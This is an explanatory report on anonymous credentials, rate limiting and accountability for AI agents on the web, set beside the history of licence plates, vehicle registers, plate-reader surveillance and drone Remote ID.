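In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum found a way to break this link, called a blind signature. The issuer signs a message without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature is copied onto the sheet inside, and the issuer would not recognise the sheet later.

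As an example with small numbers, suppose the issuer publishes n = 33 and e = 3, and keeps d = 7 secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The numbers are chosen so that raising any number to the 3rd power and the result to the 7th gives back the original number. The issuer signs a message by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it.

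1. The agent chooses the message 5 and a secret blinding factor, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the agent's user is entitled to a token, for example by asking her to log in. It then computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns 28.
3. The agent divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14.
4. The agent later shows a website the message 5 and the signature 14. The website computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

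Dividing by 2 works because the issuer in effect computed 5⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ leaves a remainder of 2. The 28 is therefore twice the signature on 5.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the website saw only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't tell that the two pairs belong together. The 7 could just as well have come from the message 4 with a blinding factor of 10, because 4 × 10³ also leaves a remainder of 7. Every message that is not a multiple of 3 or 11 has some blinding factor that leads to 7, so more computing power would not help the issuer identify the right message.

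Real systems use an n of more than 600 digits and process the message first to prevent forgery. The message is a long random serial number, so a website can refuse a token that somebody has already used. But because the issuer can't read the message, it can't vouch for any facts written there. A basic blind signature shows only that the issuer approved the holder for a token, so the restaurant couldn't use it to check whether the agent may pay a £50 deposit.

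### How an agent shows part of a credential

A later type of credential lets the agent reveal the deposit limit and hide everything else. According to *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025), Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed the first fully anonymous credential scheme in 2001. It relied on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they know a secret without revealing it.

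*SpexPay* (2026), a payment scheme for sharing radio spectrum, sets out one common type of proof. Suppose an agent knows a secret number, 7, and everyone knows that 2 to the power of that secret leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23. The agent can prove that it knows the secret as follows, again using only remainders:

1. The agent picks a random number, 5, and sends 2⁵, which leaves 9.
2. The website replies with a random challenge, 3.
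3. The agent subtracts 3 times its secret from its random number. This gives 5 − 21 = −16, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. It sends 6.
4. The website checks that 2⁶ × 13³ leaves 9, the number from the first step.

No one can learn the secret from the 6 because the random number masks it, and the agent picks a new random number each time. An agent that doesn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge, but with realistically large numbers it has practically no chance of guessing which challenge will come.

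BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, combine such proofs with a signature on a whole list of facts. In the version that *SpexPay* uses, the issuer has a private key x and computes:

```
B = g₁ · h₀^s · h₁^m₁ · h₂^m₂ · …
A = B^(1/(x + e))
```

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the facts written as numbers, such as the agent's provider, its deposit limit and an expiry date. The values g₁, h₀, h₁ and h₂ are public. The issuer picks random numbers e and s for each credential, and the signature consists of A, e and s. Because each fact has its own h, the agent can reveal m₂ and prove in zero knowledge that it knows the rest.

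If the agent showed A, websites could recognise that value as easily as an AgentDID identifier. *VeilFL* (2026), which uses a shorter version of BBS, explains that the holder therefore hides A and e and mixes in new random numbers at each showing. The website can still check the result against the issuer's public key, but two visits by the same agent look like visits by different agents.

An agent can also prove that a hidden fact meets a condition. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), which builds agent identity on such credentials, gives examples such as being at least 18 or not being under sanctions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) applies BBS+ to certificates that list an agent's tools. The agent can prove that it has a valid list without showing the tools, or that its trust level is above a threshold without revealing the level. Producing a proof took about 14.7 milliseconds and checking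 it took 13.8, compared with 0.097 to check an ordinary signature. The two steps together are still more than 200 times faster than AgentDID's identity check.

Agents also need to pass authority on. A diner may authorise her agent to spend £50, and the agent may hand the booking to a sub-agent. *PCC* (2026) describes anonymous credentials that prevent anyone in such a chain from widening the original authority, and the final proof contains no identifier for the credential. The restaurant would learn what the caller may do, which is the fifth of its questions, but not whom the caller acts for. The design is also meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually forge BBS signatures.

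### How to limit an agent that looks new every time

An agent with an unlinkable credential could send a website 10,000 requests that all look like the work of different visitors. Several schemes therefore limit how often each holder can act. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) compares three of them for use with AI agents:

| | Privacy Pass | Anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) | Anonymous credit tokens (ACT) |
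|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | A batch of single-use tokens | One credential for a fixed number of uses | One credential with a hidden balance |
| How the site enforces the limit | Rejects tokens it has seen before | Rejects uses beyond the fixed number | Checks the balance, subtracts the cost and returns a new credential |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Early cut-off for abuse | No | No | Yes |

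Privacy Pass is already in wide use. Its developers created it in 2018 so that users of the anonymous Tor browser would face fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. An AI agent's provider could log its customer in and let her agent collect, say, 100 blind-signed tokens an hour. But the agent can't safely use the same token at two websites, because they could match the token's serial number.

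ARC solves this by letting the agent derive different tokens for each website from one credential. The server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue a credential for 1,000 uses, compared with 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 single tokens of the faster kind. Checking each use takes longer with ARC, at 0.74 milliseconds instead of 0.06. In ACT, the website receives proof that the agent has enough credits left but never sees the balance. Cloudflare's demonstration gives an agent three credits with a pizzeria, and the agent spends one each time it fetches the menu.

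ARC and ACT currently require the issuer and the website to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only on websites that use Cloudflare. BBS signatures could remove this restriction because anyone can check them with a public key.

Any limit also fails if an attacker can obtain unlimited credentials. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) is a system that tries to prevent this by relying on things that are hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing PACT. In the plan described in Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), an anchor, which is a company that already knows the user, gives her browser an endorsement. When she visits a new website, the browser exchanges the endorsement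 for a credential with an allowance, which the website raises or lowers as it observes her behaviour.

An AI agent could carry its user's PACT credential, and a website would not have to give the agent any more access than it gives the user. Or the agent's provider could act as the anchor and vouch for its own agents. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was not live at the end of July 2026. A first draft of the underlying design, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), was published that month.

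Rescorla and Barnes adapt the same design to bots in their alternative to Web Bot Auth. To stop a bot from collecting several allowances with one endorsement, they make the bot send each website a code that depends on the endorsement, the website's domain name and the current time period. If the bot asks a site for a second credential in the same period, it sends the same code and the site refuses. The bot sends a different code to each site, so sites can't match the codes.

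### How harmless facts single out an agent

An agent is anonymous only among the agents that could have given the same answer. Suppose a restaurant's software knows that one of a million agents is visiting and asks it to prove four facts. Each row of the table adds one fact:

| Fact the agent proves | Share of agents it fits | Agents still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,000,000 |
| It comes from a particular provider | 20% | 200,000 |
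| Its principal lives in a particular region | 10% | 20,000 |
| It may pay a deposit of up to £50 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Its principal needs step-free access | 1% | 10 |

The first three facts leave 1,000 possible agents, and the fourth leaves only 10, even though none of the facts is a name and the cryptography works perfectly. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent. If nearly all of the provider's customers live in that region, for example, the second fact rules out far fewer agents than the table shows. An expiry date accurate to the second could single out an agent by itself, so issuers should give many credentials the same date.

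The choice of issuer can also reveal information about the user. An endorsement from a dating site shows that she has an account there, and the full set of anchors that can endorse her could work as a fingerprint. In PACT, the browser therefore proves only that the endorsement comes from one of the anchors the website trusts. This protects the user but makes it harder for the website to judge its anchors. The website has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, which in practice must be low enough for the least reliable anchor. Mozilla proposes encrypted statistics that would show how much abuse comes through each anchor without exposing individual users. The system that Rescorla and Barnes describe normally reveals the anchor, but could hide it among anchors with equivalent rules.

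Rescorla and Barnes warn that a dishonest website acting as its own anchor could give every user a different key, leaving each user in a crowd of one. A site could also keep changing which anchors it accepts and watch which requests still succeed. Public records of keys could help users check that everyone gets the same ones.

Like a signing key, even an honestly run credential system can't hide an IP address or the name in a restaurant booking.

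### How to shut out an agent nobody can recognise

Websites usually stop known abusers with a blocklist, which works only if the site can recognise an abuser who returns. Unlinkable credentials are designed to prevent that. Rescorla and Barnes accept that anonymous authentication rules out both ordinary blocklists and audits of a particular bot's behaviour over time. An issuer could cancel an abuser's credential by replacing its own key, but this would also cancel every honest user's credential.

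ACT lets a website cut off a single agent. Because the website has to issue a new credential after each use, it can end an agent's access by not issuing one. It can also deduct a few credits for suspicious requests and almost nothing for normal ones. This helps because attacks often become visible only over many requests, and a site that had to judge from one request would make more mistakes. Cloudflare also describes a version of ARC in which the agent needs a new token for every request, but if one website withholds the token, the agent loses access to all the other websites that accept the credential.

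PACT creates a similar risk when many websites share one moderator, the party that keeps track of allowances. An agent that behaves badly on one of these sites loses access to all of them. An honest user cut off by mistake would struggle to appeal, because the moderator has no record it can connect to her.

These methods also work badly for harm that appears late. Suppose an agent books a table on Tuesday and nobody turns up on Saturday. By then the restaurant has returned a new credential and can't tell which later visitor holds it. The restaurant could withhold the credential until the party arrives, but the agent couldn't use it elsewhere in the meantime, so a deposit would probably be simpler.

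Limits reduce the damage considerably. If each user's agent could hold only three unpaid bookings at a time, someone would need at least 17 credentials to make the fifty false bookings imagined in the section on signed requests. But a victim who wants compensation needs to know who made the bookings, and limits don't reveal that.

### Who may unmask an agent?

Group signatures, which Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, let a designated authority identify the signer later. Every registered agent has its own private key, but websites check every agent's signature with the same public key, so they learn only that some member of the group signed. In the usual modern design, each signature also contains the signer's identity, encrypted so that only the authority can read it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the agent encrypted its real identity. After a fraud, the restaurant can send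 the signature to the authority, which decrypts the identity (this is called "opening" the signature).

On the accountability test, this works much better than a purely anonymous credential, since the investigator needs only one signature from the victim's log and one authority's cooperation. It also gives that authority a great deal of power. The authority can open a signature with only a copy of it and its own key, so the agent and the website might never find out. A government that controlled the key could obtain a news site's logs and identify everyone whose agent had read a leaked document. An employee of the authority could sell the name of the person who asked the clinic about a test. Anyone who stole the key could open every signature in every log that websites had kept, including those from years earlier.

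Abuse might also come gradually. A law could allow opening for fraud at first, then for unpaid bills, and later for reviews that a business considers defamatory. The technology would be the same in each case, so only legal rules and the people who apply them could prevent this expansion.

Cryptography can still limit the damage. Designers can split the key among five bodies so that three have to cooperate to use it. This protects against one corrupt employee, but much less against a government that controls all five. A well-designed scheme also makes the authority prove that it decrypted the right name, and prevents it from signing in a member's place. Designers can also tie tracing to recorded misconduct. *VeilFL*, designed for anonymous participants who train an AI model together, combines a BBS credential with a tracing mechanism and counts faults under a stated policy. This approach is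 easier when software can recognise a fault, such as invalid data, than when people disagree about whether a booking was fraudulent.

The provider could plausibly do this job, because it often has the information already. When an agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider knows which customer gave the instructions and can record every website the agent visits. Anonymous credentials hide the customer from websites but not from the provider. If the credential reveals which provider is responsible, an investigator can ask that provider for the customer's name, as with a signed web request, without needing a group signature. This may not work if the provider is in a country that ignores the request. It doesn't work for an open model running on someone's own computer, where a separate opening authority would make the most difference.

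### Lent, rented and relayed credentials

Software keys are easy to copy, so someone else can end up with an agent's credential. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, so nobody can enforce a limit of one copy per agent without special hardware. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, likewise assume that attackers can copy agents at almost no cost, register swarms of them and present credentials that belong to others.

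PACT is meant to let users lend their credentials to their own agents, but a person with a good record could also rent hers to a spammer. A usage limit discourages this because every copy of the credential draws on the same allowance, leaving the lender less for herself. But Rescorla and Barnes point out that two bots can trade allowances if they use different websites. A bot that visits only shops could let another use its allowance at travel sites, and receive the other's shopping allowance in return.

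Relaying requires no copy of the key. Suppose a ticket tout's bot has no credential. When a ticket site sends it a random number, the bot forwards the number to an agent that has a valid credential and passes the answer back. The random number doesn't prevent this, because the answer is new. If the second agent has been tricked into answering what appears to be a different website, it can protect against the relay by including that site's name in what it signs, so that the proof fails at any other site. But if the second agent's owner is a paid accomplice, she can have it sign the ticket site's name.

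Binding the key to hardware makes it harder to copy. A security chip generates the key and never releases it, so a borrower needs access to the chip for every proof. The accomplice can still answer challenges for others, but she has to keep the device running, and a limit on proofs per device restricts how many she can sell. The chip's public key must not appear in the proof, or it would become another fixed identifier. If an agent runs on a provider's servers, the chip would probably belong to the provider, so its proofs would establish little about the user.

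Hardware checks can also give a few manufacturers control over who uses the web. Mozilla opposed Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal, which Google abandoned in 2023, because websites could have used it to accept only approved browsers and devices. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, protect privacy better because websites can't use them to link a user's visits. But they show that the user's device follows Apple's rules, and Mozilla argues that opening the system to other kinds of proof would weaken its privacy. Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out of their scheme to keep it widely compatible.

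In April 2026 Cloudflare proposed a test for any such system, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). People anywhere should still be able to reach the web with a device or browser they built themselves, and "if that property cannot hold, we should stop." A strict hardware requirement would fail this test, so an open web will have to tolerate some lending.

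### What if every website asks?

On-demand verification protects privacy partly because most parties an agent deals with don't ask for it. If every website challenges every visitor, the agent has to prove something everywhere, and its credential becomes a persistent mark in practice. Websites are already moving in this direction. Mozilla reports that many now ask first-time visitors for an email address or a login, or tell them to turn off their VPN, a service that hides a user's IP address. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic and offers website owners tools to decide who gets in and to charge for access.

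Websites also have less to lose by asking for information when the visitor is an agent. A person who meets a registration form may leave, so a shop that asks too many questions loses customers. An agent can fill in the form in seconds, and its user may never know. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes Cloudflare's remark that agents "put up with friction no person would". Cloudflare was describing a burden on websites, but if agents don't leave, websites also lose one of their main reasons to limit questions.

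The harm from constant challenges depends on what websites ask for. If every site learned only that the visitor was within a limit, the challenges would leave no trail. People without a suitable subscription or account would have more difficulty. Mozilla's plan lets them fall back on CAPTCHAs or a login, but Mozilla says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, so websites may drop CAPTCHAs and keep the login. Some may demand proof that a human is behind the agent, which a later section discusses.

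Commercial pressure also favors credentials that websites can link. In 2025 Cloudflare wrote that extending Web Bot Auth to identify individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk". Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a coalition to develop standards for agents that act for users. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's customers can already use a "Hashed User ID", a code computed from an account identifier, to act against one account behind a shared agent. The restaurant could use such a code to block only the customer who made the fifty false bookings.

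The code would also allow tracking if the provider gave every website the same one for a user. The restaurant and the clinic could then match their records as easily as with AgentDID. The provider could prevent this by computing the code from a secret and each website's name, so that every site would get a different code.

An agent could refuse to answer questions that go beyond what the task requires, such as where its principal lives when it only wants to see a menu. A website can easily ignore one user's refusal, but would find it harder to turn away every customer of a large provider such as Meta. The default settings of a few large agents may therefore affect how much websites can ask more than the cryptography does.

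## What does the licence plate show about visible identifiers?

A licence plate is a persistent mark that anyone can read, but only someone with access to a register can match it to a name. It therefore combines a visible mark with verification on demand. Plates have made drivers fairly easy to trace for more than a century. They protect drivers' privacy only if the register stays closed and nobody records where each plate has been, and both conditions have often failed.

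### The four layers of vehicle registration

| Layer | Who normally reads it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | Anyone who sees the car | Which car it is, as a number |
| Register | Police and others with a permitted reason | The name and address of the owner |
| Chassis number | Someone who inspects the car | Whether the plate belongs to this car |
| Driving licence | A police officer who asks for it | Who is driving, and whether they are allowed to |

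Suppose a car scrapes a parked van and drives off. A passer-by who notes the plate number learns nothing about the owner from it, but the police can look it up and get a name and address. When they find the car, they can check the chassis number, which the manufacturer stamps into the body, against the register. They can also ask the driver for a driving licence.

A licence plate works like a pseudonym that an agent always displays, while a driving licence works like a credential that an agent shows on demand. The chassis number ties a car to its registration document, much as Chan and colleagues want an agent to be tied to the identity document it presents.

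A plate identifies a car but not its driver, much as a signed web request identifies a provider but not the principal. The UK Parliament's *Motor Car Act 1903*, which introduced plates, also addressed this gap. If a driver who had committed an offence refused to give a name or gave a false one, the owner had to provide any information that might help identify the driver, and failing to do so was also an offence. A similar rule for agents would require a provider to name the customer behind a particular instance.

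### From names to numbers

Early plates named people. In 1783 Louis XVI ordered Paris coachmen to display metal plates with their names and addresses, according to Transportation History's *1893* (2019). British law in the 1860s required steam locomotives on the roads to display the owner's name. A Paris police ordinance of 1893 required every motor vehicle to show its owner's name and address, as well as a number, on a plate that "shall never be hidden". New York's first rule, in 1901, required the owner's initials.

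Numbers then replaced names. France adopted numbered plates in 1901, according to the hobbyist site Francoplaque and the French road safety observatory (ONISR, 2019). The observatory dates the driving licence to 1899 and the law against fleeing an accident to 1908. A number hides the owner from passers-by, but legibility was probably the more pressing reason for the change, since an address is hard to read on a car moving at thirty miles an hour.

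Parliament's debates in 1903 show why the British wanted licence plates. The Marquess of Granby told the House of Lords that Hampshire's chief constable had received 30 or 40 complaints over Easter about cars that had done serious damage (Hansard, 1903). The police could identify the drivers in only three or four cases, because the drivers had left. In Scotland, people hired cars and took them to districts where nobody knew them.

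Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the Secretary for Scotland, argued that if cars carried distinguishing marks, Parliament could allow them much higher speeds. He also argued that the "whole fraternity" of motorists would no longer suffer for the conduct of a small minority. Honest users of AI agents suffer similarly when a website blocks all of a provider's agents because one customer made false bookings.

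Some MPs thought that identifying a car after it had done harm would be too late to help. According to Hansard, one member said in a Commons debate that June that it was no use recognising a car by its number after it had nearly killed you, and he wanted to ban fast cars instead. An identifier prevents harm only indirectly, by making people afraid of being caught. Britain introduced plates but also kept a speed limit, and the limits on unpaid bookings described in the previous section would do a similar job for agents.

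### How stalkers used open registers

A plate number keeps a car owner's identity private only if access to the register is restricted. In the early 1990s, Senator Barbara Boxer said that in 34 US states anyone could take a plate number to a motor vehicle department and get the owner's name and home address for a few dollars. *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)*, a history by the US privacy group EPIC, collects the cases that led Congress to act.

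In the best-known case, in 1989, an obsessed fan hired a private investigator, who obtained the actress Rebecca Schaeffer's address from her California motor vehicle record. The fan used it to stalk and kill her.

Other cases began when someone saw a plate. One man copied down the plates of five young women, got their addresses and sent them threatening letters. Burglars in Iowa chose their targets by noting the plates of expensive cars. In another Iowa case, a woman with pregnancy complications went to a doctor who also performed abortions. Anti-abortion activists spotted her car near the clinic and got her name and address from state records. She miscarried a few days after the visit, and the activists then sent her a letter about "the guilt of having killed one's own child".

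The activists wanted to know who had visited that clinic, and they identified the woman, a stranger to them, by looking up her plate in the open register. If agents carried permanent marks and anyone could search the register, every website that an agent visited could find out who had sent it, though bystanders can't watch web requests the way activists can watch a car park.

### What the 1994 Act permits

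Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1994. It prohibits state motor vehicle departments from releasing personal information from their records except for certain purposes. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, lists 14 permitted uses, including:

- the work of any government agency, court or police force
- court cases, including investigation before a lawsuit
- insurance claims and fraud checks
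- notice to the owners of towed vehicles
- private toll roads
- any other permitted use, when a licensed private investigator makes the request
- any use to which the driver has agreed in writing

Lying to obtain a record is unlawful. Offenders face criminal fines, and victims can sue them for damages. At first, states could also supply records for marketing unless drivers opted out, but in 1999 Congress began requiring drivers' express consent. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2000.

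The Act ended the walk-in service that Boxer described, but it can still be abused. A private investigator can obtain an address by claiming to be preparing a lawsuit. An investigator who did this for a stalker would be breaking the law, but the Act does not specify how a department should check the stated purpose. It also does not require the department to tell the driver about the request, so she may never learn that somebody has her address. Recipients can pass the information on for another permitted use, although most must keep a record of doing so for five years.

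Law360's *Parking Cos. Face Privacy Class Action Over Plate Readers* reports that five drivers have accused four parking operators and technology vendors in Maryland of illegally taking their details from the state register to send them invoices with exorbitant fees.

Governments have the widest access. Senator Wyden's office (2025) published letters in which Democratic members of Congress urged governors to block Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) from their states' driver databases. According to the letters, about 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and Canada can search these databases through the Nlets network without help from state employees. Nlets handled over 290 million queries in the year to October 2025, of which about 292,000 came from ICE.

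Some states forbid the use of their data for immigration enforcement. But federal agencies' requests through Nlets don't include a purpose, so the states can't tell which ones to refuse. They can block an agency altogether, as five had done by then.

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security subpoenaed 17 million records of commercial licence holders at once, according to CalMatters' *As California debated sharing data on drivers, Homeland Security subpoenaed 17 million* (2026). KIRO 7's *Wash. Attorney General says protections for the state’s drivers’ data are secured* (2026) reports that an order blocked the demand in September. A register of agents and their principals would probably attract similar demands, and a rule that lets any agency search it for any official purpose would do little to limit them.

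### How cameras turned plates into a record of movements

The 1994 Act covers only information from the registers, so it does not stop anyone from photographing plates in the street and keeping a list. For most of the twentieth century this hardly mattered, because nobody could write down every number on every road.

Automatic plate readers photograph each passing car, read its number and store it with the time and place. Britain's network has more than 18,000 cameras and captures about 90 million reads a day, according to Road Safety GB's *“Explosive” report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* (2025). In the United States, cameras from one company, Flock Safety, log billions of plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras* (2026).

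A search for one licence plate number returns every stored sighting of that car. If the sightings place it outside the same house every night and the same office every weekday, the searcher can probably work out who drives it without using the register. A single sighting reveals very little. The harm comes from linking sightings, which is possible because the number stays the same wherever the car goes.

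Police officers have used licence plate readers to stalk people. *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that police and court records show at least 50 US officers accused of or charged with using the readers to track women they knew. *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (Scripps News, 2026) describes an officer who allegedly made more than 2,000 searches to track his ex-girlfriend. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), compiled for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against government abuses, lists more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops and misuse by people outside law enforcement. These figures cover only cases that came to light, and an officer who makes three searches is much harder to notice than one who makes 2,000.

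American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search plate-reader records. On 1 October 2026, Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, threw out plate-reader evidence in a drug case. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that a deputy had searched for a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The search returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states.

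In *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, Smalley (2026) explains that Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, a June Supreme Court decision. *Chatrie* held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, limits police access to the phone location histories that technology companies store. Earlier courts had consistently allowed warrantless plate searches because the cameras don't follow a person minute by minute.

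*US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hill's ruling does not bind other judges and that Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. Two weeks earlier, Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026) had reported that a district court had decided the other way. In November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama also declined to follow Hill. He cited an earlier ruling that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another.

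That reasoning was easier to defend when following a car for a month took a team of officers. Police couldn't afford to do this to everyone, but the cameras have removed that limit.

Public opposition has had an effect outside the courts. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts, according to Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*. Tokson also notes that defenders of the cameras cite studies suggesting that they reduce car theft and help solve other crimes. There is therefore a trade-off, since the same record that exposes a stalker's victim can also help police find a stolen car.

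### Cloned, hidden and missing plates

In July 1903 Lord Balfour amended his bill to make it an offence to forge licence plates or use them fraudulently. According to Hansard, he thought the offence would "not often be committed". Hansard's index for the *Motor Car Act 1903* shows that by May 1905 MPs were discussing motorcyclists who altered their numbers to avoid identification.

The British government's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team* distinguishes three problems with number plates. A cloned plate copies the number of another, legitimate vehicle. A ghost plate has a transparent film that stops cameras from reading it, though it looks normal to people. Some cars have no plate. Cloning is a form of spoofing, and the other two are forms of evasion.

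The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, a group of MPs and peers, investigated illegal number plates in 2025. It warned that one vehicle in 15 had one, and cited a site in Birmingham where new technology had identified more than 4,000 in two weeks, according to IOTA's *MPs warn one-in-15 vehicles have illegal number plates* (2025). The one-in-15 estimate covers every kind of illegal or modified plate, so cloned plates account for only part of it.

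The RAC (a motoring organisation), the plate manufacturers' association and the Motor Insurers' Bureau funded the inquiry, according to the plate seller Regtransfers. The manufacturers might profit from the stricter plate standards that the RAC wants, and The Independent reports that their association supports the group's recommendations. But even if the true rate were half as high, one vehicle in 30 would have an illegal plate.

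Carwow's *What are ‘ghost’ and ‘cloned’ plates* (2026) lists parking charges, clean-air charges and speeding penalties among the things drivers use false plates to avoid. A ghost plate leaves the authorities with an unpaid bill. When a camera catches a cloned plate, the authority looks up the number and sends the bill to the owner of the genuine car, who then has to show that hers was somewhere else. She may have to do this for every penalty until the police find the clone or she gets a new number, and the driver who copied her plate pays nothing unless the police catch him.

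Tracking can help a driver whose licence plate has been copied. If cameras read her number in Leeds and in Bristol ten minutes apart, one of the two cars must have a false plate. This check would not work for AI agents, because many copies of one agent can legitimately run in different places at the same time, so a second appearance would not show that anyone had stolen the agent's identity.

An agent's signature is harder to forge than a licence plate, because a plate displays everything a forger needs to copy it, while forging a signature requires stealing the agent's private key.

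### From cars to robots

In 2010 the British roboticist Alan Winfield and other experts drafted the *Principles of Robotics* for the EPSRC, a British research funder. One principle is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. The drafters suggested a licence and a register like those for cars, perhaps only for robots whose ownership is not obvious, such as those that roam outside a house.

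Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), by the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, proposes that robots in public spaces carry a licence plate that clearly identifies the robot and the organisation responsible for it. A registry would also give access to a database of owners and operators.

The comparison with cars works well for a delivery robot. If it knocks someone over, a witness can read the plate, and the police can seize the robot. But a plate that names the responsible organisation is closer to the Paris plate of 1893 than to a modern one. Requiring such a plate would be harmless for a delivery company, which probably paints its name on the robot anyway. It would be a bad rule for a robot that carries shopping for someone who lives alone, because a stranger could learn whose robot it was by looking at it.

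### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Software agents have no body to attach a plate to, and several things that make car registration work depend on cars being physical objects.

Few people could afford a new car for every offence, but an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost. If the operator can register a new number a second after the old one is blocked, blocking achieves little unless the register ties all the numbers to one principal.

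A missing plate is also easy to see, and a police officer who notices one can stop the car, read the chassis number and question the driver. An unmarked AI agent, by contrast, may look like an ordinary browser or sound like an ordinary caller. Nobody patrols the web as police patrol roads, so websites and phone companies would have to recognise and refuse unmarked agents themselves.

An agent may run for only a few seconds and stop before anyone complains, whereas a car usually still exists the day after an accident. The agent's register entry could outlast it, which makes the principal's name more useful than the agent's own number. A later section covers how a register could handle copied or short-lived agents.

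Borders are also a bigger problem for agents than for cars. Police in Oklahoma can look up a California plate because the states share their records through Nlets. An agent run from Brazil can book a table in London, but the British police may have no access to a Brazilian register. A worldwide network for sharing records would make the agent easier to trace, but it would also open everyone's records to officials in many more countries, some of whom would use them to find dissidents.

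The most important difference for privacy is that software would read an agent's mark from the beginning, whereas for decades most people who saw a driver's plate forgot it. Web servers normally log each request automatically, so every website an agent visits could work like a plate reader. If each agent carried one permanent number, companies could start combining those logs on the first day.

A licence plate shows everyone the same number, but an AI agent can send a different pseudonym to each website, like the separate signing keys described earlier. A register could still trace all these pseudonyms to the same person.

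## What happened when drones, cars and aircraft began to broadcast their identity?

Aircraft, most drones and a few cars broadcast their identity by radio whenever they move, so software can read their marks from a distance, much as a website would read an agent's. US drones broadcast a fixed number and the pilot's position, and receivers can't tell whether either is genuine. Aircraft broadcast a permanent address that can often be traced to the owner's name. Both systems have exposed people to tracking, and their broadcasts are still easy to forge. Connected cars handle both problems much better by using signed messages and changing pseudonyms, but few cars have used them so far.

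### What a drone broadcasts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls its system, Remote ID, a digital licence plate. It issued the rule in *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), and drone operators had to comply from September 2023. The rule covers nearly all drones except recreational ones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less. From take-off to shutdown, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts these details over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth:

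- its serial number
- its position, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of its control station, which is usually where the pilot is standing
- the time and any emergency

Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, according to the eCFR's *Minimum message elements broadcast by remote identification broadcast modules*. Pilots can also fly without Remote ID in areas the FAA has set aside.

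Anyone nearby can read a drone's broadcast with a phone app. The serial number doesn't reveal the pilot's name, and the FAA doesn't let the public search the register. But the broadcast also gives the pilot's location, so a stranger can find and confront them without knowing who they are.

Police could use a drone's Remote ID broadcast to find its pilot, as anyone else could, but learning who owned the drone took longer. *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that officers had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who typically replied within 48 hours. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this considered it too slow. The local, state and tribal agencies that GAO contacted also knew little about Remote ID.

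The rule allows for a more private identifier, the session ID. Crowell & Moring's *New Decade, New Drone Rules* describes the version in the original proposal as a random code for a single flight, which an observer could not use to link different flights. In March 2025, however, the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones* still described session IDs as an option operators might have in the future. Even then, they would not hide the pilot's position.

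The FAA had also proposed that drones report over the internet, but dropped this from the final rule. *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers*, by the drone delivery company Wing, argues that an internet system would protect customers better because the public could identify a drone overhead, but only authorised police could see its full route. That would stop a neighbour from following deliveries, but the FAA's proposal would have required private companies to store flight records for the agency, creating a central log that the broadcast system lacks.

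### The court challenge, and what changed after it

Tyler Brennan, a drone user and drone shop owner, argued that Remote ID was constant surveillance without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected his challenge in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022).

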